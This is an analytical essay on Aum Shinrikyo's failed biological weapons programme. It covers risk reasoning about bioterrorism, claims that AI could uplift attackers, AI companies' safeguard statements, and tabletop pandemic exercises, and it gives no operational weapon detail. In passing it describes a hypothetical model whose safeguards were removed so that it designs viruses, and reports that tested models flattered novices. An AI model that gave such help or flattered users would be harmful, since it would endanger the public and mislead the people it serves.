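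Bleek concludes that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the programme fail. The most likely immediate cause is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism. If it had found one, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had managed that, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and the spraying was so poor that few people outside the cult would have fallen ill.

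These explanations agree, but they are not independent. Bleek worked on Danzig's study and summarises it, and Marshall and Juelich rely on it throughout. The study depends on what convicted members remembered some 15 years later, and they had reasons to play down their own part or to blame Endo, who wasn't there to answer. Keim's analysis rests on a physical sample, not on memories, so the evidence that the anthrax was harmless is much stronger than the evidence about why the cult used it.

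### Errors passed from source to source

Much of what people read about the programme during the 1990s alarms was wrong. In *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, subtitled "A case study in the serial propagation of misinformation", Milton Leitenberg went through every allegation in response to reports that Aum had produced and spread toxic biological agents. By his account, each supposed effort had either failed or never existed, and writers had repeated "gross and gratuitous misinformation" about them. The errors mattered because the United States was then putting into operation billion-dollar plans against chemical and biological terrorism, which the Tokyo attack had done much to prompt.

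The later interviews support him on the main point, since none of the cult's biological material is known to have harmed anyone. They also show that the programme was real and large. Members produced tons of liquid and sprayed it over Tokyo, so anyone who took "failed or never existed" to mean that little had happened would have been mistaken too.

Copying can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. If ten writers make the same claim but nine of them copied it from the first, the reader has only one piece of evidence.

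### Opposite lessons

Officials in the 1990s took Aum as proof that terrorists would try to kill with disease. In late October 1995, two Senate subcommittee lawyers, John Sopko and Alan Edelman, presented a study of the cult that a blog later reprinted as *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (2013). They told senators that weapons of mass destruction might be the most serious threat to national security, citing "growing evidence" that some terrorist groups had acquired them and others were seeking them.

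Aum proves that one terrorist group wanted to use biological weapons and tried repeatedly. Bleek notes that the cult moved easily from murdering individuals to attacking crowds and that failure did not deter it, so he warns that a failed attack may precede a more successful one. The police in Kameido could have used that advice, since they had samples long before the subway attack. But the attack that succeeded used a nerve agent, so the case is better evidence for taking a violent group seriously than for expecting an epidemic.

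Sceptics emphasise the failure. Bergen calls the case "instructive". After 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit, and Bergen suggests that Bush's officials would have doubted al-Qaeda's ability to mount a large attack if they had known more of this history. Marshall and Juelich report that police and security specialists repeatedly made a similar argument. Aum had money, buildings, scientifically educated members and a leader willing to cause mass deaths, and if it couldn't build a biological weapon, they doubt that any other terrorist group could.

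A former senior member of Aum told Danzig in a 2008 interview that Asahara had come to believe the Americans deliberately exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their efforts. Bleek doubts that the US government did this, but agrees that bioterrorism is harder than people often suggest.

### How much one failure can prove

William Rosenau, who wrote a 2001 article on why the programme failed, called Aum the only terrorist group that had tried to make and use biological weapons on a large scale. That makes the case valuable, but a single failure justifies only a limited change in an estimate of the risk.

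Suppose, for illustration, that well-resourced groups succeed either 60 percent of the time (the alarmed view) or 5 percent of the time (the sceptical view), and that both views seem equally credible beforehand. A group then tries and fails. The chance of that failure was 40 percent on the alarmed view and 95 percent on the sceptical view. By Bayes' rule, which revises a belief according to how well it predicted the evidence, the probability of the sceptical view is now 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70 percent. The table continues the calculation for further groups, assuming each fails independently of the others.

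| Groups that have failed | Probability that the sceptical view is right | Chance that the next group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 32.5% |
| One | 70.4% | 21.3% |
| Two | 84.9% | 13.3% |
| Three | 93.1% | 8.8% |
| Four | 97.0% | 6.7% |

In this invented example, the alarmed view gives a group like Aum Shinrikyo a 60 percent chance of success, and the sceptical view gives it 5 percent. After one failure, someone who began evenly split between the two views should lean towards the sceptics but still give the next group about a one in five chance. Someone who began 90 percent sure of the alarmed view should still be about 79 percent sure of it. If the two rates were closer together, a single failure would count for even less.

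The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists six failed biological attacks by Aum, but they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to six. The same people made the same mistakes each time, and if the cult had no dangerous strain, spraying more of the liquid was bound to fail again. Counting the attacks as six independent trials, instead of counting Aum as one group, would wrongly raise the probability of the sceptical view above 99 percent.

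The calculation also assumes that Aum was a fair example of a well-resourced group. Marshall and Juelich object that Aum was rich but lacked the particular skills it needed. If even the alarmed view implied only a 10 percent chance of success for so badly equipped a group, Aum's failure would raise the probability of the sceptical view from 50 percent to just 51. Marshall and Juelich are right that money and a few science degrees do not amount to expertise. Their objection is easy to overuse, because one can always find something wrong with a group after it has failed. It carries weight here because the mismatch between Endo's training and his task was documented years before anyone used it in an argument about AI. The sceptics still have a point, though. The next group may be just as badly equipped, since few people want to end the world and nothing suggests that the best microbiologists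 are among them.

### Could AI have filled the gaps?

In 2023, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink used Aum to illustrate the kind of knowledge that AI could supply. The online essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* calls the cult "emblematic" of weapons whose main cost is expertise rather than materials. It argues that if AI provides the expertise, groups outside government can afford the rest. The essay is right that Aum could afford what it needed. But it assumes that advice can supply expertise, whereas Danzig thought the expertise Aum lacked was a hands-on feel for the work.

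Marshall and Juelich go further, arguing that AI could overcome both the technical and the organisational obstacles that defeated Aum, so past failures by well-funded groups no longer show that such groups will fail again. A group would not need to recruit a specialist for every part of the task. As Ovchinsky relates, they point to language models that outperform human experts at correcting laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors. They also cite a test in which Claude, given five plain-language instructions, used 12 specialised design tools to propose molecules that would bind to scorpion toxins. Laboratory experiments confirmed that 17 of them did.

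The AI forecasts' claim that AI would help with every obstacle is crucial to their argument. A hypothetical plot that has to get through four stages, with a one in five chance at each, succeeds about once in 600 attempts. If AI raises the chance to four in five at a single stage, the plot still succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. If it does so at all four, the plot succeeds about 41 percent of the time. Aum's failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own, so a chatbot that removed only one would not have changed the outcome. The case for alarm depends on AI helping at almost every stage, because even one stage where it doesn't help would hold down the overall chance of success.

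The value of technical advice to the cult depends on which account of the anthrax is true. If the cult picked the wrong strain through ignorance or a clerical slip, any competent adviser might have caught the mistake. But if Danzig's team is right and the members knew what they had, they needed laboratory skill to carry out their plan, and it is much less certain that a chatbot could have given them that. Laboratory work was also needed in the scorpion test, to find out which of Claude's designs were any good.

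Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* describes an analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, of transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial. The analysis found that language models often gave novices incorrect advice, and suggested that missing tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back. Aum already had plenty of people who were confident and wrong, and a chatbot with the same fault would have given them more bad advice. Marshall and Juelich reply that such studies are few and narrow and that newer models may have overtaken them. This is fair, because the next version of a model can make fewer errors, but it is a reason to repeat the trials rather than assume their results.

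The claim about organisation is harder to accept. Asahara would not wait two months for a working sprayer. His followers sprayed the botulinum liquid even though their tests on mice had failed to show that it was poisonous and a man had nearly drowned in it without being poisoned. The cult lacked a leader who would act on such warnings, and Asahara could also have ignored a chatbot that told him to wait and test.

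A chatbot might still have helped the cult. The results with the mice were ambiguous, and a better adviser might have explained them. A chatbot does not compete for the leader's favour and has no rank to lose by giving him bad news. Lower-ranking members could also have asked it about a pump or a test result without anyone's permission, which could have corrected some of the cult's smaller mistakes. Not all violent leaders are like Asahara, either. By one fighter's account, Boko Haram's commanders took AI's advice on how many men to send on an attack, but the group already knew this kind of raid well. A leader may take AI's advice on how to carry out his plans and still reject its advice to delay them.

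The need for secrecy may be harder to overcome than Marshall and Juelich suggest. AI would let a group consult fewer people, so fewer could reveal its plans. But Aum refused to order bacteria from ordinary suppliers because it feared leaving a trail, and questions to a company's chatbot also leave one. A group as nervous as Aum might have avoided such a chatbot, although this concern would not deter anyone who ran a model on their own computers.

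The sarin programme also counts against the organisational argument. The chemists worked under the same hierarchy, haste and secrecy that Asahara imposed on the biologists, and they still produced a weapon that killed people. Fixing those faults might have made the biological programme less absurd, but the comparison suggests that it would still have lacked people who could do the work, which the chemical programme had.

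Marshall and Juelich give another example of this from al-Qaeda, which had hoped that hiring a specialist would be the quickest, safest and cheapest way to get a biological weapon. The microbiologist it found, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, complained that he lacked staff, time, money and access to dangerous strains. He was willing to give advice but not to do any of the laboratory work himself. A chatbot could take over the advising, but al-Qaeda would still have needed someone to do the laboratory work.

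## When is the worst case a sound basis for a warning?

Aum Shinrikyo's failure is a reason to lower an estimate of the danger, but not to zero. Some warnings in both periods have relied on little more than the fact that nobody can prove the next group will fail too. This is possibility-based reasoning, in which people act because they cannot rule out an outcome, without estimating its probability.

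Even careful people slip into worst-case reasoning. In his 2003 talk on bioterrorism, the defence analyst Roberts urged Americans not to give in to "fear of the possible". In the same talk, he said that Iraq might use biological agents nobody had yet thought about, delivered "by means we never considered". He had some grounds for worry, since Iraq had admitted to an earlier weapons programme. But no inspection could have eased this particular fear, because inspectors cannot search for a weapon that nobody has thought of.

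### The one percent doctrine

The best-known example of such reasoning concerns a nuclear weapon. In November 2001, intelligence officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that al-Qaeda's leaders had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist in Kandahar shortly before 11 September. Cheney spoke of a "low-probability, high-impact event", according to Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind read out an account in which Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". A reviewer in The Christian Science Monitor's *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?* complained that Suskind's book had "too many re-created conversations", so these may not be Cheney's exact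 words.

The reasoning has four steps:

1. The outcome is conceivable.
2. Nobody can exclude it.
3. It would be catastrophic.
4. Officials should therefore act as if it were coming.

The first three statements can be true whether an event has a chance of one in two or one in a billion. The move from the third statement to the fourth leaves out probability. Cheney's version includes a figure of 1 percent, but only as a threshold, so officials respond to a 1 percent chance and a 90 percent chance in the same way.

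Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening and would kill 10 million people. A military operation would certainly prevent it but would kill 500,000. On average, the operation would save 100,000 lives (1 percent of 10 million) and take five times as many. An official who treats the attack as certain counts 10 million lives saved and orders the operation.

Officials who ignore probability also have no way to rank their fears. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron wrote in the London Review of Books in 2008 that the security agencies "had to race off in every direction at once". He described how American officials came to suspect, with almost no basis, that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of its targets in digital pictures, and how they filled Grand Central Station with soldiers at various times in 2003.

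A 1 percent chance that al-Qaeda was getting a nuclear weapon deserved an enormous effort, but much of that effort should have gone into finding out whether the true chance was closer to zero or to 50 percent. Cheney reportedly said instead that the matter was "not about our analysis".

### Lee Clarke and his critics

The sociologist Lee Clarke has defended what he calls possibilistic thinking. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he calls for more worst-case thinking, which he describes as a habit of mind that "emphasizes consequences over probabilities". In *Possibilistic thinking* (2008), he argues that there is no meaningful distribution of past large disasters from which to calculate the odds. This makes it hard to estimate the risk of a kind of biological attack that has never happened.

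Clarke does not go as far as Cheney. He wants possibilistic thinking to balance probabilistic thinking, and the article describes this as stressing consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood". In University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he points out that people buy life insurance although they will probably not die today. But this example depends on probability. Insurers set premiums from death rates, and a customer who treated death today as certain would be willing to pay almost the policy's full value for one day's cover. Clarke's other main example is the flooding of New Orleans in 2005, which his book had anticipated. He calls that disaster "predictable and predicted", so the officials who failed to prepare ignored a sound forecast, which is worse than ignoring a mere possibility.

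The sociologist Frank Furedi thinks this way of thinking has done great harm. His paper *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009) notes that on the day gunmen attacked Mumbai in 2008, British newspapers were reporting that terrorists could spread bird flu. He mainly objects that once officials call a threat unknowable, they treat their own ignorance as a reason for alarm. In February 2002 a reporter asked Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld whether he had evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that the absence of evidence was not evidence of absence. This is correct if nobody has looked, but finding nothing after a thorough search does make the threat less likely. Anyone who denies this has made the fear impossible to disprove.

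Furedi applies his criticism too widely. One of his examples is a panel that told Congress in December 2008 that a biological terrorist attack was likely by 2013. Bob Graham, a former senator, added that it could kill 10 or 100 times as many people as 11 September. The forecast was poor, but it gave a probability and a date, so it could be proved wrong, unlike a claim that an attack is merely possible. Everyone could see that the panel had been wrong when 2013 passed without an attack of anything like that size.

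In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010) argues that worst-case thinkers put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because they expect their opponents to prove that the worst case is impossible. He also objects that the same argument can support opposite policies. When volcanic ash drifted over Europe in 2010, airlines that kept flying risked a crash, while grounding the planes risked the lives of patients waiting for donated organs. Likewise, a chatbot filter might stop a terrorist or delay a scientist working on a vaccine. To decide whether to use the filter, a company needs at least a rough idea of how often each would happen and how much harm it would prevent or cause.

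### When nobody knows the odds

Sometimes people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign even rough probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds has good reason to choose B.

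The political philosopher John Rawls argued that the rule makes sense when the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about the riskier option's possible gains, and could hardly accept its worst outcome. Gardiner added that the threat must be credible, which requires some judgment of probability even though the rule was meant to work without one. Sunstein, a legal scholar, sees serious problems with the rule when avoiding the worst case is costly or risky, or means giving up large benefits. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, he says that applying the one percent doctrine to everything would probably lead to paralysis, since so many actions carry a 1 percent chance of serious harm.

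Two precautions against AI-assisted attacks differ on Rawls's second condition. Anthropic runs filters on its strongest models that block what it calls a narrow class of harmful information. Most users lose nothing they care about, so the worst case alone may be reason enough for the filters. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, made the more drastic suggestion to Transformer that developers leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of the training data altogether. He accepts that this would make the models less useful for some research but suspects that the loss is worth it. He may be right, but medicine could lose something valuable, so he needs an estimate of the danger as well as a description of it.

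Whether a company can reverse a mistake also matters. It can later add a filter to a model on its own servers, but it cannot take back copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. It therefore has a stronger reason to consider the worst case before publishing a model than after.

### From "cannot rule out" to "can"

AI companies' statements about biological weapons changed considerably between 2025 and 2026.

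| Date | Company and model | Wording | What the company was claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | "could no longer confidently rule out" | The model might help people with basic scientific training |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | "on the cusp" | The model was close to helping novices cause severe biological harm |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities" | Test results justified the safeguards |
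| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards | "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" | The model would help capable groups |

In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI applied safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that their models would give dangerous help. Saying that such help can't be ruled out describes what a company knows. It can be true even if the model would help nobody, and a company that had run no tests could say it honestly. Anthropic did give some information by saying it could "no longer" rule out such help. It had been able to do so for earlier models, but not after seeing better test results.

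Those results included Claude's success in the planning trial. A similarly designed experiment in 2023 had found that language models made no significant difference. Within a year, Claude's score on a test of solving virology laboratory problems had also risen from below that of leading experts to well above it. Anthropic had much less evidence from laboratory work. In 2024 it gave eight people basic biology tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and saw no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, so Anthropic suggested that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many people assume. The trial was too small and its tasks too simple to establish whether Claude helps or how much of an obstacle practical skill is.

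The June 2026 claim comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the company's tests of the models. The claim is about what the model does, so it can be false. Anthropic needs to support it with evidence that the model gives capable people uplift. Published tests of earlier models pointed that way. According to Transformer, when Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up the experts' research. But they confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and judging strategy badly.

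The newer claim also concerns different people. The 2025 precaution was about beginners, whereas a "well-resourced" group has money and perhaps trained staff. June's statement therefore doesn't confirm the earlier worry, since a model might greatly help a skilled team without enabling a beginner to succeed.

Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. A company that reasoned only from possibility could never reach such a judgement, because it could never rule out the worst case. However, Anthropic made the judgement itself, against a threshold it had set. The word "can" also still describes only ability. In February 2026 the company admitted that it was "not sure" how uplift measured in a test translates to the real world. It said it had only a limited understanding of the possible attackers, partly because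 it could not see restricted information.

Anthropic called the subject "low-probability/high-impact", which closely resembles the phrase attributed to Cheney. But the company did not treat the low probability as a certainty, and it responded with a filter, which does far less harm than a war if the fear proves groundless. It did not say how low the probability was. According to a footnote to the 2025 article, Anthropic's staff disagree about the size of the risk, and even about whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

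### Noah Smith's teenager

The economist Noah Smith did offer numbers. In August 2026 he described on his blog, Noahpinion, how a 16-year-old boy might end civilisation in 2029. In his scenario, the boy decides that humanity deserves to die after a girl rejects him. He finds a Chinese language model whose safeguards someone has removed, and asks it for a virus. The model designs 100 and finds an unlicensed laboratory that will make them and post them to him. He sprays them around a shopping mall. Five of the viruses work, and they spread so far before anyone falls ill that vaccines come too late and only about a tenth of humanity survives.

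Smith wrote that he had yet to hear "an even halfway-convincing argument" that this was far-fetched. He put the chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism would bring down civilisation at about 10 percent, and the chance of "truly world-changing" destruction at about 30 percent, both "off the top of my head".

The story needs at least five things to happen:

1. Someone wants to kill on this scale and carries on until he has done it.
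2. He gets hold of a very capable model without safeguards.
3. The model can design a virus far deadlier than the natural ones.
4. A laboratory makes the designs and sends them to a stranger.
5. The release starts an epidemic that outruns every defence.

If each of the five steps has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence has a chance of about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, the chance is about 33 percent. A reader who finds every step believable may therefore greatly overestimate the chance of the whole story. The rejection and the boy's taste for sad music make him easier to imagine but don't make the attack more probable. People who judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler one it contains commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

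Smith most needs evidence for the third step. He says biologists tell him that designing such a virus is extremely hard, and he replies that people have made many things that do not occur in nature, such as wheels. This shows only that such a virus might be possible. His better evidence is that Stanford researchers used the design tool Evo 2 to produce 16 working viruses that attack bacteria, some more effectively than the natural virus they started from. But these viruses do not infect people, and trained scientists made and tested them in a secure laboratory. Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses by computer, published a reply to Smith. It persuaded Belshaw, who wrote *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*.

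If an AI model does not understand what makes a virus deadly to humans, a boy who asks it for 100 viruses is no better off than if he had asked for one. All 100 will fail for the same reason, much as Aum Shinrikyo's repeated sprayings did. If each virus instead had an independent 5 percent chance of working, at least one would almost certainly work.

Smith's argument about vaccines is stronger. Distributing the Covid vaccines took months even after manufacturers knew how to make them, and a vaccine that AI designed within hours would still have to be distributed. Slow distribution makes a successful attack look worse, but it doesn't make an attacker any more likely to succeed at the earlier steps.

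Sceptics can misuse the multiplication too. Splitting a plot into more steps makes the answer look smaller each time if they forget that success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes capable enough to give each of the five steps a 90 percent chance of success, or falls short and gives each only a 10 percent chance. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a 50 percent chance. The chance that all five succeed is about 30 percent, rather than the 3 percent found by multiplying the averages, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

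Smith's 10 percent also covers every would-be attacker, not just one boy, and the risk grows with the number of attempts, so the multiplication doesn't refute him. But it shows how many separate judgements his number depends on, and he produced it without working through any of them. He also didn't say what period the 10 percent covers, so the yearly risk is unclear.

### Small chances of very large losses

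A low probability is not enough reason to dismiss a warning either. If an attack that would kill ten million people has a 0.01 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. Such an attack would happen once in 10,000 years on average, so a government that ignored the risk would almost always appear to have been right. It would still have as much reason to reduce this risk as any other danger that kills 1,000 people a year.

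Nobody knows the yearly chance that precisely, but a range may be enough for a decision. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which here means checking whether a measure would do more good than harm even at the bottom of the range. Suppose the yearly chance is between 0.001 and 0.1 percent, for an expected loss of 100 to 10,000 deaths a year. A safeguard that cut the chance by a tenth would save 10 to 1,000 lives a year on average. If it did as much harm as 5 deaths a year, perhaps by delaying medical research, a company should adopt it without waiting for a better estimate. If it did as much harm as 500, the company would have to find out where in the range the true figure lay. The method fails when nobody can defend a lower limit above zero, and showing that an outcome is conceivable does not establish one.

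The collapse Smith describes would kill more than seven billion people. If his 10 percent chance applies to a century, the expected loss is about seven million deaths a year. If the true chance is a thousand times smaller, the expected loss is about 7,000 a year. Either figure would justify requiring companies to check orders for synthetic DNA, which American law did not require when Transformer looked into it in early 2026. But Smith also wants people who hope to save the world to put this danger ahead of climate change, and to justify that he needs a figure much closer to seven million.

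## What do tabletop exercises establish about the danger?

Like Noah Smith in his blog post, research institutes have invented attackers. They use them in tabletop exercises, which are scripted crises where former ministers and generals play decision-makers. Some of the best-known death tolls in both periods come from these scripts.

The organisers write the attack before the exercise begins, deciding who the attackers are, that the attack succeeds, how fast the disease spreads, and which vaccines and drugs exist. The players receive briefings, memos and mock news bulletins, and choose the response, such as who gets vaccine first or whether to close a border. They can respond well or badly, but they can't discover that the attackers released a harmless vaccine strain, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

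### Dark Winter

The best-known exercise of the earlier alarms took place on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. John Hamre, the Pentagon official whom Clinton had consulted about *The Cobra Event*, came up with the idea. He had since moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby of the university's biodefence centre designed and wrote the exercise with two colleagues from ANSER, another research organisation. A terrorism-prevention institute in Oklahoma City paid for it.

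Many of the players had experience in government. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, played its director, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Working journalists questioned Nunn at a mock press conference, and 60 observers watched.

The script of *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) begins in December 2002. The National Security Council is meeting about Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border when it learns of smallpox in Oklahoma City. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so the players can presume someone released it. They have 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. On the first evening there are 20 confirmed cases. Six days later there are 2,000, and by 22 December there are 16,000 cases in 25 states, 1,000 people have died and the vaccine has run out.

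O'Toole, in the role of a health official, then showed the players a projection that started with 3,000 people infected in the original attack. The total grew tenfold with each generation (the people infected by the previous group), reaching 3 million cases and a million deaths by early February. The scriptwriters called these numbers "highly speculative".

Dark Winter's writers were also more sceptical about terrorists than the exercise's reputation suggests. In a memo to the players acting as attorney general and FBI director, they put the chance that a domestic group or individual had carried out the smallpox attack without a state's help at "virtually zero". They added that making the weapon would far exceed the abilities of any known terrorist organisation, domestic or international. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier briefing, in which they told the players that anyone who obtained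 the virus would face no major technical problems. The memo is fiction, and it concerns who was to blame for an attack that had already happened, not how likely one was. Still, experts who wanted a believable smallpox attack gave it a probable state sponsor, which makes Dark Winter a poor illustration of what a cult or an amateur could do.

A month after Dark Winter, Nunn told a House hearing that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Few other people took much notice until 11 September, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. Vice President Cheney watched videotapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing soon after the attacks. Rumsfeld later cited the exercise in his notes to "War President", a chapter of his memoirs. Dark Winter clearly reached powerful people, but it is harder to tell how much it changed their minds, because they had just seen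 terrorists kill thousands and were about to see the anthrax letters. The September attacks were evidence about intent, but they added nothing to what was known about who could obtain smallpox.

### How contagious was smallpox?

The projected 3 million cases depend on each patient infecting about ten others. Epidemiologists usually start from the basic reproduction number, or R0. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, a review of the smallpox evidence, defines it as the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody intervenes.

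Published estimates of how many people each smallpox case infects are mostly lower than ten. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* treats two to five infections per case as plausible for historical smallpox and cites an earlier suggestion of three. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* gives a higher figure, 6.87, taken from an earlier range of 4.52 to 10.1. Ten is just below the top of that range. The briefing in Dark Winter gave the players a historical figure of 13 to 20, which is above all of these estimates.

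Some records suggest much lower numbers. In most of about twenty outbreaks, nearly all from the 1960s and early 1970s, the average patient infected fewer than two people. But critics of Dark Winter can't simply substitute this figure, because many people in those places were immune and health workers were trying to stop the disease. An average over a whole outbreak also doesn't show how fast the disease spread at first. Any outbreak that began with one patient and died out must average less than one infection per case, because everyone except the first patient caught the disease from someone else in the outbreak.

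The organisers defended as cautious their assumption that each smallpox patient would infect ten others. Data from Europe indicated that a patient could infect 10 to 20 people, and the disease had never broken out in a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as that of 2001.

The European figure is real but unrepresentative. In Yugoslavia in 1972, 11 early cases led to 140 more, or about 13 each, and one patient infected 38 people. The next generation of cases infected only about 0.2 people each, on average. The anthropologist Ronald Barrett objects that Dark Winter's organisers overlooked who caught the disease in that epidemic. The patients were mainly marginalised Kosovan Albanians with relatively little access to public health services, which made the outbreak harder to control. Oklahoma City might also have struggled to control an outbreak, but not necessarily for the same reasons.

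Lost immunity doesn't justify a number above the published estimates of R0 either, because R0 already assumes that nobody is immune. Crowding and travel might justify a higher number, and no historical outbreak can settle whether they do. But the players also heard that smallpox usually passes between people within about six feet of each other, so a traveller can carry it to another city without infecting more people than he would have at home.

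The organisers have a better case for a high transmission rate at the start of an outbreak. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, focuses on the first step of transmission because much of the early spread happens before anyone recognises the disease. Doctors who had never seen smallpox might well miss it for days.

Keeping the number at ten for three steps in a row is much harder to defend. When travellers brought smallpox to Europe between 1958 and 1973, quarantine and other controls appear to have cut transmission by about 75 percent after the first cases, according to *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks*. The players in Dark Winter had no vaccine left and expected none for at least four weeks, so they might not have matched that reduction. But they could still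 isolate patients, and frightened people were already staying away from shops.

### What one number does to the projection

The table starts with the same 3,000 cases each time and changes only the number of people each case infects.

| Infections per case | First cases | New cases, first generation of spread | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten throughout | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
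| Ten, then 2.5 after a 75 percent cut | 3,000 | 30,000 | 75,000 | 187,500 |
| Three throughout | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| Three, then 0.25 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 2,250 | about 560 |

Ten is only about 3.3 times three, but the difference compounds with each generation, so the third generation is 37 times as large. In the last row, the epidemic is nearly over by the third generation.

The number of infections assumed per case also affects how adequate the vaccine supply looks. Dark Winter's scriptwriters assumed that each case had 100 contacts. At three infections per case, the four groups add up to 120,000 people with 12 million contacts, exactly the number of doses in the national stock. At ten, the cases would have more than 330 million contacts, more than the population of the United States. Twelve million doses could still have been too few at the lower rate, since officials would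 have missed some contacts and also vaccinated soldiers and nurses. But a player who concluded that the stockpile was hopelessly small did so partly because of the infection rate the organisers had chosen.

### From Atlantic Storm to Munich

The last row of the table uses the assumptions of Atlantic Storm, another smallpox exercise, held on 14 January 2005, in which the players represented leaders from both sides of the Atlantic. In briefing material published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022), each person in the first generation infected three others, and each person in the second infected an average of only 0.25, because vaccination and other controls had begun to work. According to the Center's notes for observers, the organisers also lowered the death rate from the historical 30 percent to 25 percent, partly because some victims would have modern medical care.

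Atlantic Storm still exposed a real problem under these milder assumptions. According to Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*, four European countries and the United States, which had bought more vaccine since 2001, had enough for their whole populations, but Italy and Sweden had enough for only about a tenth of theirs. The gap surprised the players, who had to argue about sharing. One of the organisers put the world's supply at about 700 million doses, enough for roughly one person in ten. The players could have learned about this shortage at almost any assumed rate of spread, because the figures came from an inventory of real vaccine.

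Johns Hopkins returned to the subject in May 2018 with Clade X, an exercise in which a fictional group releases an engineered virus. A campaign page bearing the name of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) later listed "150+ million deaths" from an unknown or engineered virus alongside the 50 million deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic. A footnote attributes the larger figure to the Clade X model. The 1918 figure is an estimate of actual deaths, while the Clade X figure comes from assumptions about a virus that does not exist, and readers who skip the footnote will miss this difference.

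Event 201, a tabletop exercise that Johns Hopkins ran with two partners in October 2019, simulated a natural coronavirus pandemic. Covid-19 appeared within weeks, and the organisers had to explain, correctly, that they had not predicted it. Coronaviruses had already caused two serious outbreaks in people since 2002, so another was a sensible subject for practice, but nobody at the exercise had estimated when it would come.

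NTI began its own series around the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. NTI's *Tabletop Exercise for Senior Global Leaders on International Response* describes the first exercise, held on 14 February 2019, which dealt with gaps in the international response to a deliberate outbreak. In the 2020 scenario, the virus caused more than 2 billion cases and 50 million deaths. Two years later, NTI brought together 22 leaders for a scenario that ended, after 20 months, with 2.2 billion cases and over 120 million deaths (NTI 2022). The 2025 exercise was the first in the series built around AI, and it had about half as many deaths as the 2022 one. The totals depend on what each year's organisers wanted to rehearse, so the lower toll is not good news about AI.

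### The AI-enabled pandemic

The AI exercise took place in February 2025, and the organisers published their account that December. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 participants and two co-chairs, the former American energy secretary Ernest Moniz and the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger. The participants included two people from the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, the founder of an AI safety organisation in China, the head of the German army's microbiology institute, and a counterterrorism specialist.

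Their scenario had three stages, which the organisers called moves:

| Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | What the players learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | An engineered enterovirus had reached 13 countries |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | An extremist group had released it, and had used biological design tools |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Distribution of a vaccine was beginning |

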